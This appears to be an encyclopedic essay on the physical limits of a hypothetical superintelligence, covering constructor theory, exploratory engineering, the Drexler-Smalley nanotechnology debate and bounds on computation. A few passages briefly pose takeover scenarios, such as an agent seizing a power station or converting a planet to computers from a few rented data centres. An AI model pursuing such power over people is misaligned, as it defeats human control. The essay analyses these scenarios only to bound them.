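# Physical limits on what a superintelligent agent could achieve or control

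## What a superintelligence is, and what is disputed about its limits

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers disagree about what one could do. Some expect it to do what people already do, only faster and better, while others expect it to have almost unlimited power. Physics and mathematics bear on this disagreement because some limits apply to any agent, however intelligent. No signal can travel faster than light, every machine needs energy and gives off heat, some processes can't be predicted beyond a certain point in time, and some problems can't be solved by any program, however long it runs. These limits also rule out any forecast of a superintelligent agent causing unprecedented suffering that would require more energy or time than the universe supplies.

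### Defining the agent

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve a goal, whatever that goal may be. A chess engine is an agent whose surroundings are just a chess game. A company, which operates in a much larger environment, is arguably an agent too.

Writers differ on how much more capable than humans a superintelligence must be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Wikipedia, requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". That is impossible in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, where nobody can beat a careful player. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, therefore requires only that the agent be strongly superhuman or, where nobody can do better, optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares superintelligence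 with organisations instead of individuals. It requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner.

They also describe the theoretical end of the scale. The Legg-Hutter score, a proposed universal measure of intelligence, averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

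Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simple environments count for more. An idealised agent called AIXI is defined to get the highest possible score, but no physical computer can run it, and programs can only approximate it from below.

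The most useful definition for a study of physical limits comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power, memory and bandwidth, that must still obey the laws of physics. If this agent cannot do something, nothing less intelligent can do it either, so a single proof covers every system that anyone will ever build. But if we show that this agent could do something, we learn very little about whether a real machine could.

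Taken literally, the definition is in tension with itself, because physical law also limits how much computing a given amount of energy and space can support. The sensible reading is to assume the agent has the best possible software and as much hardware as physics permits, and then ask what it still could not achieve or control.

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons such an agent might do little better than a person at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that no agent can ever be good at it. Their main example of the second is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially and make long forecasts unreliable for any forecaster. They accept that such an agent could do much better than humans at many other tasks.

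The AI systems of late 2026 meet none of these definitions. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, with clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. Yet OpenAI has already used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

### Two slogans

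People who doubt that a superintelligence would do anything very strange often say that intelligence is not magic. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on what AI might achieve. He grants that intelligence may be very powerful but says "it isn't magic fairy dust", because building hardware and running biological experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He rejects just as firmly the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, argues from physics that a superintelligence would have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, as we do, and that its heat engines would be subject to the usual efficiency limit. Its power stations might therefore be better than ours but still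 look familiar to a human engineer.

In reply, the blogger Expertium accepts the physical limits but points out in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* that people call things magic well before they would break any law of nature, and that some humans can already do things that seem magical to others. The first example is Trevor Rainbolt, who plays GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. In one video he places a picture of plain blue sky in Indonesia, and he also identifies Jordan from a patch of pavement.

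One commenter on the forum copy of *Intelligence Is Not Magic* wrote that the video is heavily cherry-picked and that Rainbolt himself attributes the skill largely to deliberate practice. Others asked what the feat had to do with intelligence. These objections weaken the inference from Rainbolt to superintelligence, but not the narrower point that onlookers are poor judges of what is impossible.

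In spring 2025 Scott Alexander tested o3, then OpenAI's newest model, on the same game and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. His broader question was whether a superintelligence could do things that humans cannot imagine. A chimpanzee that climbs a tree to escape humans cannot foresee ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and humans may be just as unable to foresee what a superintelligence could do. Alternatively, the step from chimpanzee to human may have been the only one of its kind. People can imagine starships that they cannot build, and perhaps all remaining advances are also ones that people can imagine.

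From an unpublished photo of some rocks and a home-made flag, o3 named the right spot in Nepal, near the village of Gorak Shep. It failed on a close-up of a Michigan lawn, and it identified the Mekong only on its fourth guess from a photo of brown water. Alexander was slightly reassured, since the model seemed to use clues that a person could follow, such as vegetation and rock type. Readers who repeated the test got mixed results, which he reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. o3 placed one photo from Kyrgyzstan in Colorado, and on one benchmark the best AI systems were about level with human professionals. These results did not settle the helicopter question, and the game probably never could have, because humans are already astonishingly good at it.

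The slogans "Intelligence is not magic" and "Your threshold for magic is low" are both true. They are compatible because the first is about the agent and the laws of physics, while the second is about the agent and its audience. Neither is quantitative, so someone can accept both and still have no idea whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, to argue that skill cannot overcome every handicap. AlphaZero plays at about 3500 on the Elo rating scale and a grandmaster at about 2500. The post estimates that, at roughly 200 points per pawn, AlphaZero should drop to about 1500 without its queen and lose badly to the grandmaster.

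Nobody seems to have tried this with AlphaZero, but a few people working independently of the regular Leela Chess Zero project have since adapted its engine, which is also superhuman, for handicap games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by December 2025 a human needed nearly International Master strength (about 2400) to break even in blitz against the engine without its queen. That is several hundred points above the post's estimate. In slow games at Jerusalem, the engine gave up a rook and played at blitz speed against opponents who had an average rating of 2166 and ninety minutes each. It won 18 of the 31 games and lost five.

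*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a challenge the following spring in which the engine played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. Several grandmasters took part, with three minutes a side plus one second per move. One of them, the world-class blitz player Jeffery Xiong, beat the engine 20 to 14. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the event, expects the engine to do worse with every minute added to the clock.

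A strong enough human with enough time presumably still beats an engine that starts without its queen, so the post's claim that a limit exists holds up. But its guess about where the limit lies was far off, at least for fast games and for an engine specially trained for handicap play.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) uses "magic" to mean strategies that people could not recognise as solutions even from a description, because the strategies depend on laws nobody yet knows. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In this sense, the people of 2017 have magic relative to the people of 1517. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can list everything a superintelligence might try. Limits from physics are worth collecting because they do not depend on guessing what it would try.

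But a bound on energy or speed doesn't need such a list. If the chimpanzee had understood the conservation of energy, it still could not have predicted the helicopter, but it could have worked out that raising a 70-kilogram human ten metres takes at least 70 × 9.8 × 10, or about 6,900 joules, by any means, including those nobody has thought of yet. The bound holds only if the law behind it does, and one of Expertium's commenters suspects that even thermodynamics may reflect our models more than the world.

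### Units and a sense of scale

The joule is the standard unit of energy, and lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. A watt is one joule per second, so it measures the rate at which something uses or gives off energy. A ten-watt lamp uses 36,000 joules in an hour.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or three bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average information gained is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits per toss because its results are easier to predict.

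Physicists use the same idea for matter. The entropy of a gas measures how many microscopic arrangements of its molecules are compatible with what we can observe from outside. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One bit of missing information about the molecules therefore corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which connects information to heat. The total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls, which is why pudding, in Amodei's example, does not unstir.

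Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold difference is three orders of magnitude.

A few powers, in round figures, help to keep the later numbers in proportion.

| | Power in watts | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
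| One human brain | 20 | |
| All human brains (8 billion) | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 8 billion times |
| World power use, all fuels | 2 × 10¹³ (20 terawatts) | about 125 times |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion times |

All human thinking runs on less than one per cent of the power that humanity uses. The Sun gives off as much energy in one second as people would use in 600,000 years at the present rate, and nearly all of it goes off into space. A general shortage of energy in the solar system would therefore not stop a superintelligence from doing more than we do.

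### Three questions that people run together

The rules of chess allow a position with nine white queens, since a player may promote all eight pawns. Whether White can reach that position against a grandmaster depends on where the pieces stand and how the grandmaster responds. Even an engine that could reach it generally would not, because an engine that plays to win will usually give checkmate long before it has nine queens.

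Arguments about superintelligence mix up three questions: what can exist at all, what a given agent could bring about from where it starts, and what would cause it to do so. These correspond loosely to what is possible, feasible and plausible. Physical laws can settle only the first question, and not always. Genewein and colleagues list familiar limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and mathematical proofs that some problems are undecidable. They admit that it is hard to tell from this list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain.

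What an agent could achieve from its starting point depends on much besides intelligence. Amodei draws on economics to explain this. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and an agent can likewise have more intelligence than it can use. He names five things that may limit it: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of the system, the cooperation of humans and their institutions, and physical law. Most of these limits loosen with time, as a clever agent builds better instruments or finds a way round slow experiments, but physical law does not. A claim that a superintelligence "could" do something is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies a starting position and a deadline.

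Suppose someone fears an agent that turns a planet into computers and runs suffering minds on them. We can use physics to calculate how much computation the planet's energy would support. Whether an agent that starts with a few rented data centres could get that far, against people who want to stop it, depends as much on industry and conflict as on physics. Why it would want to is a separate question, and the evidence on that concerns how people build such agents and what goals the agents end up with.

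## Physically possible, feasible and plausible

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, imagines a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. He calls it "logically possible, but implausible". Those two judgments leave out most of what we would want to know about the recipe, which is whether a law of physics rules it out and, if none does, whether anyone could carry it out starting from the equipment we have now.

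### The ladder

This table orders the meanings of "possible" so that anything possible in one sense is also possible in every sense above it.

| Step | What it takes to get there | An example that gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | The description contains no contradiction | A perpetual motion machine |
| Physically possible | No law of physics, as we know the laws, forbids it | A Dyson swarm (a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light) |
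| Feasible | A known or credible series of steps leads to it from present resources | A Moon base |
| Plausible | It also has an identifiable cause, which gives it a probability worth acting on | A data centre larger than any that exists today |

A perpetual motion machine can be described without contradiction, unlike a largest prime number, but it would violate the conservation of energy. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) compares two explanations for why a particular machine of this kind won't run: it would break a conservation law, or one of its axles exerts too little torque on a wheel. Both may be true, but an inventor who knows only about the torque will try to fix the machine with a better axle. Deutsch adds that perpetual motion is impossible only because energy also has a lowest value. Otherwise, a system could supply its surroundings forever while its own energy fell without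 limit, and the total energy would stay the same.

A Dyson swarm would break no physical law, and each collector would be a spacecraft with solar panels, which people already build. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, though, a complete swarm would need a collecting area about 550 million times the surface of the Earth, and people dispute whether any credible series of steps leads there. A Moon base needs much less. Astronauts have landed on the Moon, and crews have lived in orbit for a year at a time. The United States and China both say they plan a base, so with a generous deadline it arguably belongs one step lower in the table, next to the data centre. The cause of larger data centres is easy to identify, since companies build them expecting to make money.

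### Two ways to slip

The fact that physics permits a technology is no reason to expect it by any particular date, but people often treat it as one. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes this forecast and splits the reasoning behind it into two claims. The first is that AI systems improve very fast once they automate AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems can then build the spacecraft in a couple of years. Forecasters rarely argue for the second claim, because hardly anyone has worked out how hard the spacecraft would be to develop.

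The opposite mistake is to conclude that physical law forbids something because nobody can do it. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen points out that Leahy was technically competent and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. But his experience was with chemical explosives, which get their energy from rearranging the bonds between atoms, and it gave him no basis for judging a bomb that splits nuclei. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts (eV; 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), while a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million eV when it splits.

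Deutsch's rule, which would have helped Leahy, is that a valid argument that something is impossible must ultimately rest on a law of nature. Deutsch lists controlled fusion and immortality among the disputes in which people have mostly relied on intuition instead.

### Deutsch's claim that knowledge is enough

Deutsch goes much further than this rule. In a passage from one of his books, quoted in the blog post *Travelling at the speed of light*, he says that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by people with the right knowledge.

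His 2012 paper makes the claim precise. A task is a set of changes from given inputs to given outputs, such as from iron ore and fuel to steel and waste gas. A constructor is anything that can bring about those changes and remain able to do so again. A catalyst is one, and a factory comes close. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well it could retain the ability to do so. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) keeps essentially this definition.

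The claim is that, with enough knowledge and wealth, people could perform any task that no law of nature forbids. To see why, suppose no law forbids a task, but no amount of knowledge could remove some obstacle to it. That obstacle would hold everywhere and always, and a statement that it does would be a law of nature forbidding the task, which contradicts the supposition. The only possible obstacles are therefore a lack of knowledge or wealth, which Deutsch calls parochial.

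*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a Substack essay, raises the objection that Deutsch's claim looks like a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. The essay replies that the interesting part is the absence of barriers to knowledge. Both points have some merit. The argument works only because Deutsch calls every truly permanent obstacle a "law", and his laws of nature include large-scale regularities such as the second law of thermodynamics as well as the laws of particles. Even so, the claim requires anyone who says that something can never happen to name the law that forbids it. Deutsch himself allows that the principles of his theory may be false.

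For judging what a superintelligence could do, the more useful test is how the claim copes with deadlines, with shortages and with other people.

Deutsch's claim treats a deadline as part of the task, since the passage in his book covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". For example, light takes about 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, so a message could get there within five years but not within four. But the claim doesn't specify how long anyone would need to acquire the right knowledge. If no physical law forbids curing ageing by 2040, the claim implies that some knowledge would be enough to do it, but not that a superintelligence could find that knowledge in time.

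Resources are part of the task in the same way. Deutsch's example is making gold from hydrogen. Turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold takes at least (*M* − *m*)*c*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light. If the gold has one kilogram more mass than the hydrogen, this is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or the energy humanity uses in 75 minutes. The task is impossible with less energy, and Deutsch presumes that no real machine could get close to this limit.

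He calls a task *pharaonic* if it includes all the preliminaries, such as building the machine and finding the raw materials. The name refers to the pharaoh who made the Israelites gather their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on what resources are available, so its possibility is much closer to feasibility than that of an ordinary task. People who ask what an AI system could do from a few rented data centres are asking about pharaonic tasks, whereas the dichotomy in its usual form is about ordinary ones.

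The claim is least helpful when an agent faces opposition. Deutsch recognises that people, unlike iron ore, can resist, and he imagines a message from space designed to make humanity carry out arbitrary instructions, through threats or offers of trade. He doubts that any message could do this reliably and leave us just as ready to obey the next one. But that doubt is about human creativity and does not follow from the dichotomy. When both sides have knowledge, "given the right knowledge" is an incomplete condition. In tic-tac-toe, no amount of knowledge lets a player force a win against a careful opponent. An agent that wants to seize a power station may be in the same position, depending on what the defenders know.

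### Laws that nobody has discovered yet

All of this assumes the laws of physics as we now understand them, and people have been wrong about those laws before. Nielsen gives the example of the Hiroshima bomb. To somebody who had never heard of nuclear weapons, it would have seemed obviously impossible that two inert pieces of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. Within a few decades, physicists learned enough about relativity, particles and chain reactions to see that it was possible. A superintelligence might likewise discover that some of our present limits are wrong. The commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* who had doubts about thermodynamics made a version of this argument.

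In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that we already know all the laws that underlie everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. He is referring to the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for gravity that is not too strong.

His argument depends on the Core Theory being an *effective field theory*, which specifies the range of energies where it applies. Newton's law of gravity gave no such range. Even after it had passed every test in the solar system, nobody could tell whether it would fail at high speeds, at great distances or for antimatter. In an effective field theory, the physicist picks a cutoff energy, and unknown processes above the cutoff can affect particles below it only through correction terms. In a simple case, the first correction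 is proportional to the particle's energy divided by the cutoff. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have explored individual particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ eV. Chemistry happens at a few eV, so the corrections there should be a few parts in a hundred billion, unless the coefficients have very unusual values. Even the fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen releases only 1.8 × 10⁷ eV.

That deals with unknown behaviour of the known fields. There might also be unknown fields, and Carroll has two arguments against their mattering.

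If a new particle interacts with electrons, a collision between an electron and its antiparticle must be able to produce it. This follows from crossing symmetry, a property of field theories. Such a particle would also give the Z boson, a known heavy particle, an extra way to decay, which would shorten its life and widen the spread in energy of its decay products. Researchers at the Large Electron-Positron Collider measured this width precisely and expressed the result as the number of kinds of light neutrino, 2.984 ± 0.008. Three kinds are known, so the measurement rules out another particle below about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interacts as strongly as a neutrino. Even neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a human body in a lifetime, about one hits anything. Heavier particles could exist, but they would have to be very rare nearby, or astronomers would have noticed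 their mass.

A new force could still build up from many particles that are individually undetectable, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for such a force and found that at ranges above a tenth of a millimetre it must be weaker than gravity, which is far too weak to feel between two people. At atomic distances it must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

Carroll concludes from this that the last discovery in fundamental physics that engineers put to use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle discovered in 1947. In his view, all new technology since then, including quantum computers, uses already known particles and forces in cleverer ways.

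This reply answers the example of the bomb rather well. In 1900 nobody had explored the energies at which nuclei split. Physicists have now explored energies about a thousand times higher than those of nuclear reactions, so another surprise of that sort would have to come from somewhere else. Carroll himself names a few possible sources, including forces that depend on how particles are arranged and a hidden pattern in the apparently random outcomes of quantum measurements. Nobody has found a sign of either. He also leaves out black holes and the early universe, where gravity is too strong for his version of the theory. Because the argument assumes relativity and quantum mechanics, it isn't separate evidence for the light-speed limit, which rests on direct tests.

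A superintelligence could operate outside everyday conditions. Carroll says that any undiscovered particles either interact too weakly to manipulate or decay within zeptoseconds (10⁻²¹ seconds) of being made in accelerators that cost billions. An agent much richer than humans could afford the accelerators, but the decay would be harder to overcome.

New physics could also restrict what an agent can do. Relativity added a speed limit that Newton's laws lacked. Quantum theory forbids exact knowledge of a particle's position and velocity at the same time, which classical physics allowed. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes the laws of quantum theory as "tighter" than the classical ones in several well-defined ways. Some old limits have also survived hard tests. Around 1930, energy seemed to vanish in radioactive beta decay, and Wolfgang Pauli saved the law of energy conservation by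 proposing a particle that nobody had seen, now called the neutrino. Deutsch notes that physicists would have dropped both the particle and the law if the proposal had explained nothing else, but the neutrino became indispensable.

So it seems reasonable to treat the known laws as firm for anything made of ordinary matter, and somewhat less firm for agents that work with black holes. But knowing the laws is not enough to know what can be built. Carroll says explicitly that the Core Theory doesn't help much with psychology or economics, and the same is true of most engineering.

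### Exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, coined the term *exploratory engineering* for working out what future machines could do before anyone can make them. An exploratory engineer describes a design in enough detail to calculate its performance from established physics. The design may include parts that present factories can't make, but it must not depend on any undiscovered effect. A sound calculation shows that at least that level of performance is physically possible, but failing to find a design is very weak evidence that something is impossible.

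Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is the classic success. In 1903 he argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. His equation is

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed that the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass when the fuel has run out. To escape the Earth a rocket needs about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the time spent fighting gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the full rocket must weigh e^(11.2/4.5), or 12 times as much as the empty one. That is hard but not absurd, and dropping empty stages on the way makes it easier. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is over 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could thus tell which fuels were worth trying, with no means of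 building either rocket.

Arthur C. Clarke did something similar for communications. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. About 19 years before engineers put the first one into orbit, Clarke saw that three of them could relay radio, television and telephone signals across nearly the whole world.

Epoch AI gives both examples and admits that it chose them to make its point. If somebody could list all the failed attempts as well, the record "might look far less rosy". We can't estimate a success rate from two successes without a count of the failures. Whether Tsiolkovsky's equation is right doesn't depend on what happened to other people's designs, and a reader can check it. But selection bias is a problem when someone uses the famous cases to argue that a new design will probably get built, or built soon, because the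 failures would include sound designs that turned out too expensive or that nobody wanted.

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed that more people do this kind of work with assumptions about AI added. The analyst first picks one technology and defines it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and makes copies of itself from local material. The analyst then makes assumptions about the AI, perhaps that each AI worker can replace a human remote worker and runs on a single H100, a common AI chip. The number of workers, their speed and the robots available to them can all vary. Finally, the analyst estimates how long these workers would need to develop the technology, or what it would cost them. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy run by robots.

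Epoch AI responds to the complaint that nobody can model a superintelligence by considering a billion AI systems, each only as good as the top human experts. If these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Smarter systems might still succeed if the expert-level ones would probably fail, so in that case the analysis only shows where the disagreement lies, which Epoch AI also counts as useful.

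Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering as easier than ordinary forecasting because it requires a credible path rather than a date. This is in some tension with the last step of the procedure, which is to estimate how long the work would take. Deutsch's composition principle, roughly that a properly connected network of possible tasks is itself possible, supports the search for a credible path but doesn't help estimate the time needed. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being finished on schedule. All ten may be physically possible, but the chance that the whole project is on schedule is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

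### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's own main proposal is hard to classify as physically possible, feasible or plausible. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he described *molecular assemblers*, devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in the right positions. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he worked out the physics for a desktop factory in which tiny conveyors bring molecules together in a dry environment, small parts join into larger ones, and the products include more factories. He calculates that making moving parts a million times smaller lets them operate a million times faster.

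Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought robots could never build things atom by atom. He addressed how soon such robots would arrive in his 2001 *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, writing "The simple answer is never". Hal Finney's mailing-list post *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* (2001) reproduces the article's main passages. Smalley imagines a robot that places up to a billion atoms a second. At that rate, one robot would need about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, so such schemes need robots that copy themselves or an enormous number working side by side.

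Smalley then makes two objections. The first is the *fat fingers* problem. Atoms in a molecule all affect one another, so a robot that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours, which takes many manipulator arms. But the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across (a millionth of a millimetre), and the arms are themselves made of atoms, so they won't fit. The second is the *sticky fingers* problem. An atom will bond to the arm that carries it, so the arm often can't release it in the right place.

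In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduces four letters in which the two men debate whether molecular assemblers are possible. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that place individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins, following a genetic code) position reactive molecules very well without fingers. The atoms in a reacting molecule stay bound to their neighbours without being held, so a machine needs to position only the molecule.

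Smalley welcomed the comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler's assembler. If the assembler works like an enzyme, he argued, it needs water and can build only what is stable in water. No living thing makes steel or a crystal of silicon. If the assembler works without water, he said, Drexler had to explain a whole area of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

Drexler replied that his factories contain no enzymes. Positioning the molecules would replace the solvent and random motion of a test tube, he argued, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. For well-chosen reactants, he expected about a million operations a second, with the reliability of a digital switch. Smalley answered that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that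 more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The claim about water looks like the weakest part of Smalley's case. In a 2004 letter, which the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints, Drexler said that no scientist he had heard of would endorse it. Drexler was not neutral, and he had co-founded the institute, but chemists had been running enzymes in organic solvents with only traces of water since the 1980s. The "fat fingers" objection rules out one design, which Drexler says he never proposed. Smalley cites no physical law that forbids other designs in either objection, and by Deutsch's rule he needs one to argue that they can never work. Smalley ended by taking Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea cannot work, but the lack of a known method does not show that physics forbids it.

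But the short list is a serious objection to feasibility. Drexler answered it with a theoretical analysis that he could say had withstood ten years of scrutiny, though no one had yet made a part.

Laboratories have since narrowed the gap a little, both by moving atoms mechanically and by designing proteins. Physicists at IBM had already used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials in 1989. In 2003 a group in Osaka used mechanical contact alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put silicon atoms back into the gaps. This suggests that the fingers are not always too sticky, although Smalley had claimed only that they often would be. The method is also extremely slow. In protein design, David Baker's laboratory in Seattle produced a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work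 of this kind. Both Smalley and Drexler could have cited this work in support of their views. Smalley held that precise chemistry needs something much like an enzyme, while Drexler's route begins with molecular machines in solution and uses them to build drier and stiffer ones.

Nobody has yet built a factory that way. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field in its early stages, with uses mostly in specialised areas. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible. The slow progress is weaker evidence against feasibility than it looks, because few people have tried to develop the technology. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that this work receives relatively little funding.

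Whether molecular manufacturing is possible, feasible or plausible depends on what one means by it. Every cell contains machines that build with atomic precision in water. Nielsen thinks an easily made self-replicator that is hard to defend against is plausible, and he points out that something similar has happened on Earth at least twice, at the origin of life and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. Those precedents are good evidence for wet replicators, which Smalley never denied, but little evidence about dry ones. Drexler's desktop factory is physically possible as far as anyone can tell, but nobody has shown that it is feasible. The obvious thing to watch is the length of Smalley's list of reliable reactions, because a factory that copies itself needs enough of them to make all its own parts.

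## How much computation physics allows

Any agent needs matter and energy to think, which limits how much it can think. A machine's energy sets its maximum speed, its energy and size together set its maximum memory, erasing information gives off heat, and signals take time to cross the machine.

### Speed, memory, heat and delay

To compute, a machine must move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. In quantum mechanics a state is a combination of energy levels. If level Eₙ has probability pₙ, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ), where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The two states are perfectly distinguishable only when the overlap is zero. For any x ≥ 0, it is true that cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Put x = Eₙt/ħ and average over the levels. At zero overlap the cosines and the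 sines both average to zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, or

t ≥ πħ/2E

The Margolus-Levitin limit allows a machine at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the machine's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This is about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. Sharing the energy equally among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each of N processors then has 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed (Lloyd, 2000, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*).

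The limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein reached it by asking what happens when something falls into a black hole. An object with more information than this could take more entropy out of the world than the black hole gained, and total entropy would fall. For one kilogram in one litre, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

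Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics are one-to-one, so two different arrangements of all the particles never turn into the same arrangement. Erasure halves the number of possible states of the memory, so the number of possible states of its surroundings must at least double. Their entropy therefore rises by at least k ln 2, and they receive at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes this figure as far above what any hardware achieves.

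Ordinary logic gates routinely lose information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the input could have been any of three pairs. If all four possible input pairs are equally likely, two bits go in and 0.81 bits come out, so the gate loses 1.19 bits.

Cooling a chip lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but on Earth it saves no energy overall. A refrigerator has to do work to move heat from the cold chip to the warm room, and even a perfect one brings the total back to kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature of the room.

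A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R, where c is the speed of light. Light crosses ten centimetres in a third of a nanosecond and the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds. An Earth-sized computer could do an enormous amount of computation, but a signal could make only about a dozen round trips per second between its opposite sides.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its total energy, mc² or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, sets this limit.

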